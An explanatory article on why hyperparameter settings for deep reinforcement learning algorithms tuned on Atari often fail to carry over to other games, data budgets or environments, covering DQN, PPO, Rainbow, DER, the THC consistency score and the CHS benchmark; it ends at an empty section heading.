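# Why deep reinforcement learning algorithms tuned on benchmarks often need retuning in new environments

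## Reinforcement learning, its hyperparameters and the Atari benchmark

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and researchers have used it to play video games, steer simulated robots, and control stratospheric balloons and a fusion reactor. Every deep reinforcement learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are numbers that a person has to choose before training begins. Researchers settled on the usual values for many of them using the Atari benchmark. Values that work well on the benchmark where an algorithm was developed often work badly elsewhere, and someone then has to search for new ones.

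### The learning loop

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*, such as a game, a simulator or a physical machine. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. In an Atari game the observation is the screen, the action is a joystick movement, and the reward is the change in score. The reward is the agent's only feedback. It doesn't show which action would have been best, and it may arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to it.

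An *episode* runs from a reset to a natural end, such as the end of a game. The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible, that is, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the next one counts for about 37% of its full value. Atari agents usually make 15 decisions a second, so 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play. Researchers judge agents on their undiscounted score but deliberately train them on the discounted sum, because agents generally score better that way, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

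### From Q-learning to DQN

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. After each step, the algorithm compares this old estimate with a fresher one, built from the reward that just arrived plus the estimated value of the next state $s'$. The gap between them is the *temporal-difference error*:

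$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The update closes a fraction of that gap, $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The fresher estimate is then 3.97 and the error $\delta$ is 1.97, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 2 to about 2.2. The fresher estimate depends on the estimated value of the next action, and this circularity is a large part of why the method is delicate.

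A table with one entry per state is impractical when the state is a television picture. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore introduced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which replaces the table with a *neural network*, a function with many adjustable weights. The network takes the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated value for each possible action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error, and the learning rate now sets how far the weights move at each adjustment.

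Several other components keep training stable, and each has its own hyperparameters. The *replay buffer* stores recent experience, typically the last million steps, and the network trains on small random batches from it. Consecutive game frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would be inefficient. It can also create a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, for example, nearly all of its new data will come from the left of the screen.

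The *target network* is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm uses to compute the $r + \gamma \max Q$ part of the error. Without it, every adjustment to the network would also shift the target the network is trained toward. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library for agents of this family, includes a configuration that refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps.

A *multi-step update* adds up several real rewards before using an estimate of the later ones. This spreads information about a reward to earlier states faster but makes the target noisier. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) compared one, three and five steps in *Rainbow*, which combines DQN with six later improvements. Three and five steps both did well early in training, and three did best by the end.

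The *update period* is the number of steps between updates to the network, and four is standard on Atari. With batches of 32, the network trains on each stored step about eight times on average before the buffer discards it. Halving the period would double the training computation and train the network twice as much on the same experience, which can help or harm learning.

The *exploration rate* $\epsilon$ is the probability that the agent ignores its estimates and acts at random. Mnih and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there. Random actions let the agent discover better moves, but they help little in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves.

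Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the other algorithm that recurs in this literature, and it works differently. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, train a network that outputs a *policy* directly, meaning a probability for each action. PPO has no replay buffer of old experience. It plays for a while with the current policy, makes several passes over that fresh data, and then plays again. The danger is that repeated passes over one batch push the policy too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and old probabilities of each action taken, along with an estimate $\hat{A}_t$ of how much better than average that action was, and it maximises

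$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a clipping range, not an exploration rate. Once the ratio leaves this range, moving the policy further in the same direction does not improve the objective. The objective usually includes two more terms, each with its own coefficient. One trains a value estimate, and the other rewards randomness in the policy so that it keeps exploring.

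### Counting the choices

A *hyperparameter* is any number or option that a person fixes before training, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. The discount factor, learning rate, buffer size, update period and clipping range are all hyperparameters. A *setting* is a choice of values for all of them.

The clipping range shows how much a single hyperparameter can affect performance. Schulman and colleagues tried three values on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result on each task. A range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. With no clipping or other penalty, the average fell to −0.39, worse than acting at random, because of a very bad result in one environment.

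These choices have multiplied. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted them for algorithms from three decades:

| Algorithm | Year | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
| DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 25 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 34 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 41 |

Agent57 is a descendant of DQN built to beat the human reference score on Atari, and DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. The number of hyperparameters has grown mostly because newer algorithms add to those of older ones. Rainbow has DQN's sixteen, four more from a scheme for replaying instructive experience more often, and five from its other additions. The totals are approximate, since they leave out the shape of the network (its layers and their sizes) and PPO's 24 include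 details that come from popular implementations and not from the original paper. Other ways of counting would give different numbers but much the same trend.

Researchers can't try every combination of hyperparameters, since even three values for each of DQN's sixteen would give about 43 million settings. Hessel and colleagues followed the usual practice of starting with the values from the papers that introduced each component, then adjusting the most sensitive hyperparameters by hand, one at a time. For the learning rate, they compared three values. Settings published this way are ones that a few people found to work well on their benchmark, and nobody knows how far they are from the best.

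PPO's designers wanted an algorithm that would be "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning", but their paper has separate hyperparameter tables for the seven robot tasks, for a 3D humanoid and for Atari.

### The Atari suite

Most of the evidence on how well hyperparameter settings transfer comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a learning program can play its games. Every game has the same interface, with a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 18 joystick actions, and a reward equal to the change in score. The games differ a good deal from one another, and people with no stake in the research wrote them, which makes it harder for researchers to build a test around their own method.

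The usual Atari suite has 57 games. The emulator runs at 60 frames a second, but agents normally choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between. Some benchmarks count frames and others count decisions, which can cause confusion. The standard *data budget*, the amount of interaction an agent may train on, is 200 million frames per game. That is 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play. The Atari 100k benchmark uses 26 of the games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, roughly two hours of play. The two budgets differ by a factor of 500. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) treat a change of budget as a change of conditions that may call for new hyperparameters even when the game stays the same.

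Raw scores from different games cannot be averaged sensibly, because one game counts in single points and another in thousands. Researchers therefore rescale each one:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human reference player scores 1, or 100%. If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's normalised score is 0.5.

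Dozens of normalised scores still have to be combined into one. The mean can be dominated by a single game, as it was for two of the algorithms that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which scored above 50 on James Bond. The median is too insensitive, since an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this drops 65 of the 260 scores at each end and averages the middle 130.

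The interquartile mean is the same whether a setting does poorly or fails outright in its worst quarter of runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting it beside other figures, including the average shortfall below human level, which does reflect such failures.

The other difficulty is that runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes a run's randomness, can reach very different scores, and deep reinforcement learning papers often report five runs or fewer. When Agarwal and colleagues compared one algorithm with itself on Atari 100k, using 100 runs on each side, the two medians could still differ by 20%. A small gap between two settings, measured on a handful of runs, may well be due to chance.

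### One setting for every game

Along with the software, Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune on a few games and then test, ideally once, on games they have not used. They named five for tuning (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and drew 50 others at random for the test. Statisticians keep test data apart from training data for the same reason. When Bellemare and colleagues did this, one of their own methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

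DQN popularized the use of a single hyperparameter setting across many Atari games. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and hyperparameters on seven games, beating all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. Two years later, a larger version covered 49 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that it worked "out of the box" with the same tuning parameters for every game. Rainbow also used a single setting for all 57 games on which it was tested.

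Mnih and colleagues could use one learning rate for several games partly because they made the games more alike. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which kept the errors on a similar scale. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Outside Atari, a user has to decide again whether this is acceptable.

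Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did not always follow this custom: some chose their hyperparameters on the entire suite, and others optimised them separately for each game. Using one setting for all 57 games is a weaker achievement if researchers chose it using all 57, because no unused games are left to test it on.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call a reinforcement learning algorithm general may mean that a trained agent, with its weights fixed, still performs well when its game changes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. They found that even the most robust of the standard deep algorithms lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, most of them simplified, while human players improved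 on 13.

They may instead mean that the same algorithm, with the same setting, learns well when it starts from scratch in a new environment. That is the subject here, and an algorithm can do it even if the networks it trains fail completely in other environments. DQN learned many games with one setting, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one of those games could not play another well.

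Or they may mean that the algorithm learns well in the new environment after being retuned there. This standard is the easiest to meet but takes the most computation to check, since it requires a new search in every environment. It also explains why Machado and colleagues objected to tuning game by game. A score tuned that way looks the same in a results table as one from a fixed setting, but it shows what an algorithm can reach after a search rather than what a user gets without one.

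## How well settings carry over between Atari games

In 2017, Hessel and colleagues chose Rainbow's settings for runs of 200 million frames per game. Two years later, two teams ran Rainbow with 500 times fewer frames. The team that kept the original settings found Rainbow far behind a new method, while the team that changed them found it ahead.

### Rainbow with two hours of play

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) proposed the small budget of the Atari 100k benchmark in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* because they wanted agents to learn Atari games about as quickly as people do. Their method, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), gets more training out of the benchmark's two hours of play by learning a simulator of the game. The agent plays for a while, and a neural network learns from the recording to predict the next screen and reward. PPO then trains the policy in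 this simulator, and the improved policy returns to the real game to gather more data. By the end, the agent has made about 100,000 decisions in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one.

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow on 26 games, chosen because at least one of them beat random play within the budget. SimPLe learned faster on almost all the games. Rainbow needed at least twice as many decisions to reach the same score on more than half of them, and more than ten times as many on Freeway.

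Rainbow had been tuned before this comparison, but only on Pong, and with each agent making a million decisions instead of 100,000. Several values were tested for each of five hyperparameters, with five agents trained on each setting. The best values were the ones Rainbow already had.

The scores in their own tables suggest why. After a million decisions on Pong, the original setting averages 20.6 points out of a possible 21, so other settings could improve on it very little. After 100,000 decisions, it averages −19.5, barely better than the −20.4 of random play. The candidates included updating the network at every decision and starting to learn after 500 or 5,000 decisions, which is close to what worked a few months later, but these changes could make little visible difference to the Pong score after a million decisions.

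### The same algorithm with a new setting

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) kept the Rainbow algorithm but changed its settings. Two of the three had helped design Rainbow. The new version later became known as Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER).

| Hyperparameter | Rainbow | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Update period | 4 decisions | 1 decision |
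| Multi-step length | 3 | 20 (10 in later versions) |
| Decisions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
| Convolutional layers in the network | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |

The paper's main text presents the first three rows as the changes that matter, while the learning rate and the smaller network appear only in an appendix. So van Hasselt and colleagues changed only hyperparameters, if the shape of the network counts as one. They also removed the limit on the replay buffer, which had no effect because 100,000 decisions could not fill a buffer of a million.

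Van Hasselt and colleagues used a multi-step length of 20 for DER, while Obando-Ceron and colleagues give 10 as its standard value. The discrepancy is harmless because Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 20 steps with five runs each and found no statistically significant difference between 10 and 20, but 5 steps did much worse.

The update period matters more, and simple arithmetic shows how much it changes. Over 100,000 decisions, an update every fourth decision gives 25,000 updates, and an update at every decision gives 100,000. The warm-up widens the gap. Rainbow waits for 20,000 decisions before it learns anything, which leaves

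$$\frac{100{,}000 - 20{,}000}{4} = 20{,}000 \text{ updates,}$$

while DER makes $100{,}000 - 1{,}600 = 98{,}400$, nearly five times as many. With batches of 32, Rainbow trains on each stored step about 6 times on average and DER about 31 times. For comparison, the original 200-million-frame runs made about 12.5 million updates. There, a warm-up of 20,000 decisions is 0.04% of the budget. With 100,000 decisions, it is a fifth.

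Van Hasselt and colleagues tested what DER's extra updates contributed. Going back to one update every four decisions, with everything else as in DER, hurt performance more than shortening the multi-step length did. Making the batch four times larger on that schedule, so that the network saw as many stored steps in total as DER's did, was still significantly worse than DER. The number of separate updates seems to matter, not just the amount of replayed data.

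With the new setting, called DER, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median normalised score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, though the scores in their table give 16. Rainbow's original setting, which they also tested, did much worse. They say they did not tune exhaustively, so DER is probably not the best that Rainbow can do in 100,000 decisions.

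Rainbow's win did not last, because their comparison used the first version of SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues then improved. In the final version of their paper, they call the two methods level, with each ahead on 13 games, and the published scores support this. Rainbow therefore looked far worse than SimPLe with its original setting and about as good with the new one. Which method leads also depends on the number of decisions allowed. Kaiser and colleagues found that PPO, with its standard hyperparameters and no simulator, had caught up with SimPLe by 500,000 decisions.

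DER's settings were tuned for a budget of 100,000 decisions, but they were still a poor choice for some of the games. At that budget, DER scores higher than the original Rainbow on 22 of the 26 games, often by a wide margin. On Road Runner, for example, it averages 9,600 to Rainbow's 524. It scores lower on Boxing, Breakout, Gopher and Krull. The two sets of scores come from different teams and different code, so the small gaps mean little, but on Gopher DER's average is less than half of Rainbow's, at 350 compared with 748.

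An early design of Kaiser and colleagues' simulator had a term in its training objective whose weight had to differ from game to game. They considered this impractical for a broad set of games and redesigned the simulator so that it no longer needed the weight.

### 108,000 training runs

DER shows that a change in the data budget can require new settings, but it is a single case, and van Hasselt and colleagues changed several hyperparameters at once. Obando-Ceron and colleagues systematically studied whether the best value of a hyperparameter stays the best when the algorithm, the data budget, or the game changes.

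They trained two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), on the same 26 games, with five seeds for each setting. DrQ(ε) is a variant of DQN that trains on slightly altered copies of the screen images and, like DER, was built for the 100,000-decision benchmark. They trained both agents at two budgets, 100,000 decisions and 10 million decisions (40 million frames). The larger budget is a fifth of the standard 200 million frames, which would have taken too much computation.

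A footnote in the paper equates 200 million frames with 500,000 decisions. The correct figure is 50 million, but the error doesn't affect the results.

The paper lists 12 hyperparameters, which its appendix splits into 21 rows, partly because it treats the convolutional layers, which process the image, separately from the dense layers, which turn the result into action values. Some are familiar from DQN: the discount factor, learning rate, batch size, multi-step length, exploration rate, update period, target network period, and replay buffer size. Others concern the network, such as its width, depth, and type of normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers. The study took about 108,000 training runs.

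Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they varied the hyperparameters one at a time, but the number of runs shows that they did. Even with only two values for each of 12 hyperparameters, a full grid would have 4,096 settings and need more than a million runs at a single budget across two agents, 26 games and five seeds. Dividing the 108,000 runs by the 260 combinations of agent, game and seed gives about 415 tests per agent over both budgets, which is enough to change one value at a time and leave the rest at their defaults, but far too few for a grid.

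The experiments at 40 million frames use DER's default hyperparameters, which were chosen for runs of only 100,000 decisions. DER updates its network at every decision, so it makes about 10 million updates in 40 million frames, whereas Rainbow, which updates every four decisions, would make 2.5 million. Every other hyperparameter was tested at DER's higher update rate. A narrower network or a stronger penalty on large weights may therefore do well partly because it offsets the effect of so many updates, and it might lose its advantage at Rainbow's update rate. Experiments that change one hyperparameter at a time can't show whether it would.

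They also tested fewer values at the larger budget, where a single run takes a day or two, and picked by hand the ones that had looked most informative at 100,000 decisions.

### A score for consistency

To summarize so many runs, Obando-Ceron and colleagues devised the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. Despite its name, a high score means a hyperparameter is inconsistent and will probably need retuning. A score of zero means its values rank in the same order everywhere.

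They compute it for one hyperparameter at a time. In each condition, such as one game, they measure how well each value performs and put an interval around the result to reflect the spread between seeds. The main text describes this interval as the mean plus or minus a standard deviation, but the appendix describes it as an interquartile mean with its 95% confidence interval. They then rank the values by the upper ends of their intervals, and values whose intervals overlap share positions. For example, if the values in second and third place overlap only with each other, both get rank 2.5.

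For each value, they next take the gap between its highest and lowest rank across the conditions, and divide by the largest gap possible, which is one less than the number of values. The score is the average of these fractions. With $m$ values and $r_c(v)$ for the rank of value $v$ in condition $c$,

$$\mathrm{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v} \frac{\max_c r_c(v) - \min_c r_c(v)}{m-1}.$$

Here is an invented example, with four batch sizes in two games:

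| Batch size | Game A | Rank in A | Game B | Rank in B | Gap | Gap ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400–600 | 1 | 10–20 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 250–350 | 2.5 | 40–50 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 200–300 | 2.5 | 60–80 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 30–70 | 4 | 100–120 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |

The average of the last column is 0.58. The extreme batch sizes swap places between the games and contribute almost all of it.

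If a third game gives the same ranks as game A, the score stays at 0.58, even though two of the three games agree perfectly. Adding a game can never lower the score, because the gap between each value's highest and lowest rank can only stay the same or grow. A single odd game can therefore raise it. A hyperparameter whose five values rank in the same order in 25 games and in reverse order in the 26th would score 0.6.

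The score thus depends heavily on how many conditions go into it. The way to see this is to ask what it would be if the rankings were pure chance. For $m$ values ranked at random in $k$ conditions, without ties, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{k}.$$

With five values this gives:

| Conditions compared | Expected score for random rankings |
|---|---|
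| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 26 | 1.00 |

Scores for agents, budgets and games can't be compared with one another because they cover different numbers of conditions. The agent and budget comparisons have two conditions each, while the game comparison has 26. A score of 0.4 would mean no agreement at all between two agents or two budgets, but remarkably good agreement across 26 games.

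This holds regardless of how Obando-Ceron and colleagues combined the games when they compared agents and budgets, which is unclear from the paper. Their definition keeps the game fixed, which would give each game its own score. But they plot one bar per hyperparameter, and the appendix ranks values by interquartile means, which they compute elsewhere by pooling all 26 games. Under both readings, the gap is between two ranks. They can't have taken it across all games and both agents at once, because the scores between agents would then be at least as high as those between games, and they are lower.

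Ties can also make the score misleadingly low. If the intervals for all the values overlap, every value gets the middle rank, and the score is zero in every comparison. A low score can therefore mean either that the ordering is stable or that five seeds were too few to find one. In the second case, a low score is not evidence that the old value is safe to keep.

The score also does not reflect the size of the differences. Swapping first and last place counts the same whether the gap in return is 10% or tenfold, as long as the intervals do not overlap. Averaging the score over all 325 possible pairs of games would give a fairer comparison between games, and make the result comparable with the scores for agents and budgets.

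### From one agent to the other

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that the best hyperparameter values mostly carry over between DER and DrQ(ε). All the scores in this comparison are below 0.5, and they tend to be lower at 100,000 decisions than at 40 million frames, where batch size and multi-step length have the highest scores.

Scoring below 0.5 is a weak test because two random rankings would score between about 0.36 and 0.5, depending on the number of values. The scores near the bottom of the range are better evidence, unless ties produced them. This is also the conclusion that depends most on the score, since the paper's learning curves for individual games show some strong differences between the two agents.

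It is not surprising that the two agents gave similar results. As Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out, both are forms of Q-learning and make the same number of updates in the same games. Their default values are also identical in every row that the paper fills in, except one for a component that only DER has. The result is evidence about moving a setting between similar algorithms, but not about moving one from DQN to PPO, which has no replay buffer or target network.

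### From one budget to another

The comparison between budgets is on firmer ground, because the paper also gives results averaged over the 26 games. Several of the orderings reverse:

| Hyperparameter | At 100,000 decisions | At 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's ε | best below 0.00015 | best at 0.015 |
| Update period | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 does much better than 1 |
| Multi-step length | best around 10 | lower values best, down to 1 for DER |
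| Width of convolutional layers | a quarter of the standard width is worst | a quarter of the standard width is best |
| Normalisation of dense layers | layer normalisation is worse than none | layer normalisation is best |

Adam's ε and the update period have the highest THC scores. These scores can be compared because they rank hyperparameters under the same two conditions, and the averaged results agree with them. The update period's high score is expected given how DER was developed. As the budget increases, the best update period moves from DER's 1 back towards Rainbow's 4, or beyond it, and the best multi-step length likewise moves back from 10. These shifts reverse two of the changes that van Hasselt and colleagues had made by hand.

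Adam's ε is more surprising, since most people never touch it. Adam is the usual method for adjusting a network's weights. It keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient, which is the direction and strength of the adjustment the data call for, and a running average $\hat v$ of the gradient's square. The step it takes is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

Adam divides by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, which gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of other weights. The small constant ε (unrelated to the exploration rate) prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the steps of any weight whose gradient is small compared with ε. If a weight's gradient is steadily 0.001, an ε of 0.00015 gives a step of 0.87 times the learning rate, and an ε of 0.015 gives 0.06 times the learning rate. The same change barely affects a weight with a gradient of 1.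 Raising ε a hundredfold makes Adam behave more like plain gradient descent, in which weights with small gradients move little. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that both agents could gain from such a high value, a result they call perplexing.

Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, is another example. Reinforcement learning agents usually don't use it, and both agents here set it to zero by default. For DER at 40 million frames, 0.1 performed best on average, 0.5 came second, and zero came fourth.

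These reversals may not hold for other starting points, because each comes from changing one value in a setting meant for 100,000 decisions. A user who started from Rainbow's setting at 40 million frames might gain nothing from a larger ε. But the reversals still matter to anyone who takes a published setting and runs it for longer, as most people do.

### From one game to another

Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that the scores are highest in the comparison between games, and infer that most hyperparameters would need further tuning in a new environment. The scores would be higher there almost automatically, because the gap is taken over 26 games instead of two conditions, so they can't show on their own that settings carry over less well between games than between budgets. The inference has to rest on the per-game results, which are striking enough to support it.

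Batch size is the clearest example of a setting that carries over poorly between games. For DrQ(ε) at 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was the best tested on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest but the worst on nearly all the other games. The ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo is nearly the reverse of the ranking on Gopher. An average over the 26 games would favour the larger batches and hide their worse results on those four games.

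For DER, cutting the convolutional layers to a quarter of their width was best on Assault, Crazy Climber, Road Runner, Seaquest and Up'n Down, and worst on Breakout, Krull and Q\*bert. The usual discount factor of 0.99 was best on 12 of the 26 games, including Alien, Breakout and Kangaroo, but it was the worst value tested on Private Eye. For DrQ(ε), dense layers of 768 units were best on four games, and 128 units were best on most of the others. DER showed a similar split, but the wide layers were best on different games, so settings don't always carry over even between two such similar agents.

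Gopher gets an analysis of its own in the paper. These are the gains in return from changing one value of DER at 40 million frames:

| Hyperparameter | Default | Better value on Gopher | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step length | 10 | 1 | about 28 times |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.5 | about 5 times |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 | about 4.5 times |
| Batch size | 32 | 4 | about 4.5 times |
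| Adam's ε | 0.00015 | a much higher value | about 2 times |

Multiplying these gains together, for a product of more than 5,000, would be misleading because each came from a separate experiment in which the other four values stayed at their defaults. All five changes may well fix the same problem. Even so, a 28-fold difference from a single value is far larger than chance among five seeds could plausibly produce. Gopher is also one of the four games on which DER did worse than the original Rainbow at 100,000 decisions, and Rainbow's multi-step length of 3 is closer to 1 than DER's 20.

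Other per-game results are less reliable. With five seeds and half a dozen values of a setting, some value will come out on top in every game even if none of them matters, and luck will change which one it is. One width's win over another on Amidar or Hero could easily be an accident. The more reliable results are those where a value goes from best in one game to worst in another, as the batch size of 4 does, or where the gain is several-fold.

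The findings also suggest a risk in the custom of tuning on a few games and testing on the rest. Three of the five tuning games that Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2012 (Asterix, Freeway and Seaquest) are among the 26 in this study. DrQ(ε) did best with a batch size of 4 on only four games, and Asterix and Seaquest are two of them. Someone who tuned the batch size on the three tuning games would probably have chosen 4, which was the worst value on nearly all the others. Kaiser and colleagues took a similar risk when they tuned Rainbow on Pong alone.

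Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that "a *single* set of hyper-parameter choices will never suffice" for strong performance across all environments, and that agents will need ways to adjust their hyperparameters during training. They say that doing this well would require measurable descriptions of environments that go beyond labels such as "sparse rewards". They suspect that the reversals arise because an agent's training data and targets keep shifting as it learns.

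The paper's experiments covered two closely related agents, changing one setting at a time from the default, on 26 games that Kaiser and colleagues had selected for being learnable. No value of the batch size, network width or discount factor was best on all of these games, and on some of them the default was many times worse than the best value. This is strong evidence against expecting one setting of these agents to be close to the best on every game. It doesn't rule out that an untried combination of settings, or a redesigned algorithm, could do well on all of them. The paper also doesn't estimate how much normalised score an agent would lose on average across the 26 games by using the best single value instead of the best value for each game.

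## Judging an algorithm by one setting across all tasks

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of loss directly, on environments small enough to run hundreds of thousands of times. The benchmark they propose, called the CHS, compares algorithms by how well each one does with a single setting for a whole group of environments, whereas the usual practice is to look for a new setting in each. The journal version is titled *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*.

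### The four steps

1. Run every setting of an algorithm in every environment a few times. Three runs each can be enough.
2. Convert all the returns to a common scale from 0 to 1.
3. Average each setting's scores over all the environments and keep the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that one setting many more times in each environment, for example 100, and report those results.

The conversion in step 2 ranks each run against all the others. For each environment $E$, the experimenter puts the returns of every run, from every algorithm and every setting, into a pool $\mathcal{P}_E$. The score of a return $x$ is the share of the pool that it beats:

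$$\text{score}_E(x)=\frac{\text{number of returns in } \mathcal{P}_E \text{ that are lower than } x}{\text{number of returns in } \mathcal{P}_E}$$

Suppose the pool for one environment holds ten returns: 10, 12, 15, 20, 22, 60, 150, 240, 300 and 480. A return of 240 beats seven of the ten and scores 0.7, and the top return scores 0.9. The top return would still score 0.9 if it were 4,800, so one extreme result can't dominate the average as James Bond did for two Atari algorithms. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a closely related formula.

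However, a score only measures how a run compares with the others in the same experiment. A run that scores 0.9 beat 90% of those runs, but all of them may have been poor. Adding some very poor settings to the sweep would raise the scores of all the other runs.

An invented example shows how step 3 works, with three settings of one algorithm:

| Setting | Cartpole | Lunar Lander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
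| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.550 |

Per-environment tuning would use setting A in Cartpole and setting C in Lunar Lander, and report scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Under the CHS, the algorithm has to use the setting with the best average in both environments. That setting is A, so the Lunar Lander score falls to 0.30. Setting B is decent in both environments, but its average is slightly lower than A's.

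### Four algorithms in six small environments

Patterson and colleagues tested the method on two deep algorithms, DQN and DeepQ, and two older ones, QLearning and ESARSA. DQN differs from DeepQ only in that it limits the influence of very large errors on the network's updates. QLearning and ESARSA use tile coding instead of a neural network. They lay several overlapping grids over the possible states and learn a weight for each cell.

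The six environments are long-standing benchmarks. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Mountain Car it drives a weak car out of a valley, in Acrobot it swings up a jointed arm, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. Cliff World and Puddle World are small maps with hazards to avoid. Patterson and colleagues tried 48 settings of each deep algorithm and 72 of each tile-coding algorithm, and ran every setting 250 times in every environment, for a total of 360,000 runs. They treated each setting's average over its 250 runs in an environment as its true performance there.

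The problem was clearest with DeepQ. It looked reliable in all six environments when each had its own setting, but the single setting with the best average did worse than a random policy in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The four algorithms ranked in the same order under both methods in this example, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the failure.

Patterson and colleagues measured how much each algorithm loses by comparing its score under the CHS with its score under near-optimal settings for each environment. The losses varied a good deal between simulated experiments, and the largest were almost 0.4. Because the scale is a ranking, a loss of 0.4 means that the fixed setting beat 40 percentage points fewer of the pooled runs, not that the agent earned 40% less reward.

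The tile-coding algorithms lost more performance than the deep ones, which is unsurprising because they had 72 settings to choose from in each environment and the deep algorithms had 48. Extra settings help more when each environment gets its own setting than when one setting is used for all of them. An algorithm will therefore tend to look more sensitive to its settings when the experimenter tries more of them.

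No single learning rate for DQN solved all six environments, or even most of them. DQN does well over a wide range of learning rates in Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, so testing on only these three, which papers often use together, can make it seem to need no tuning. A wide range also works in Puddle World, but it overlaps very little with the range that works in Cartpole. In Lunar Lander, DQN is sensitive to the learning rate even when that environment is considered alone.

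### Wrong rankings from few seeds

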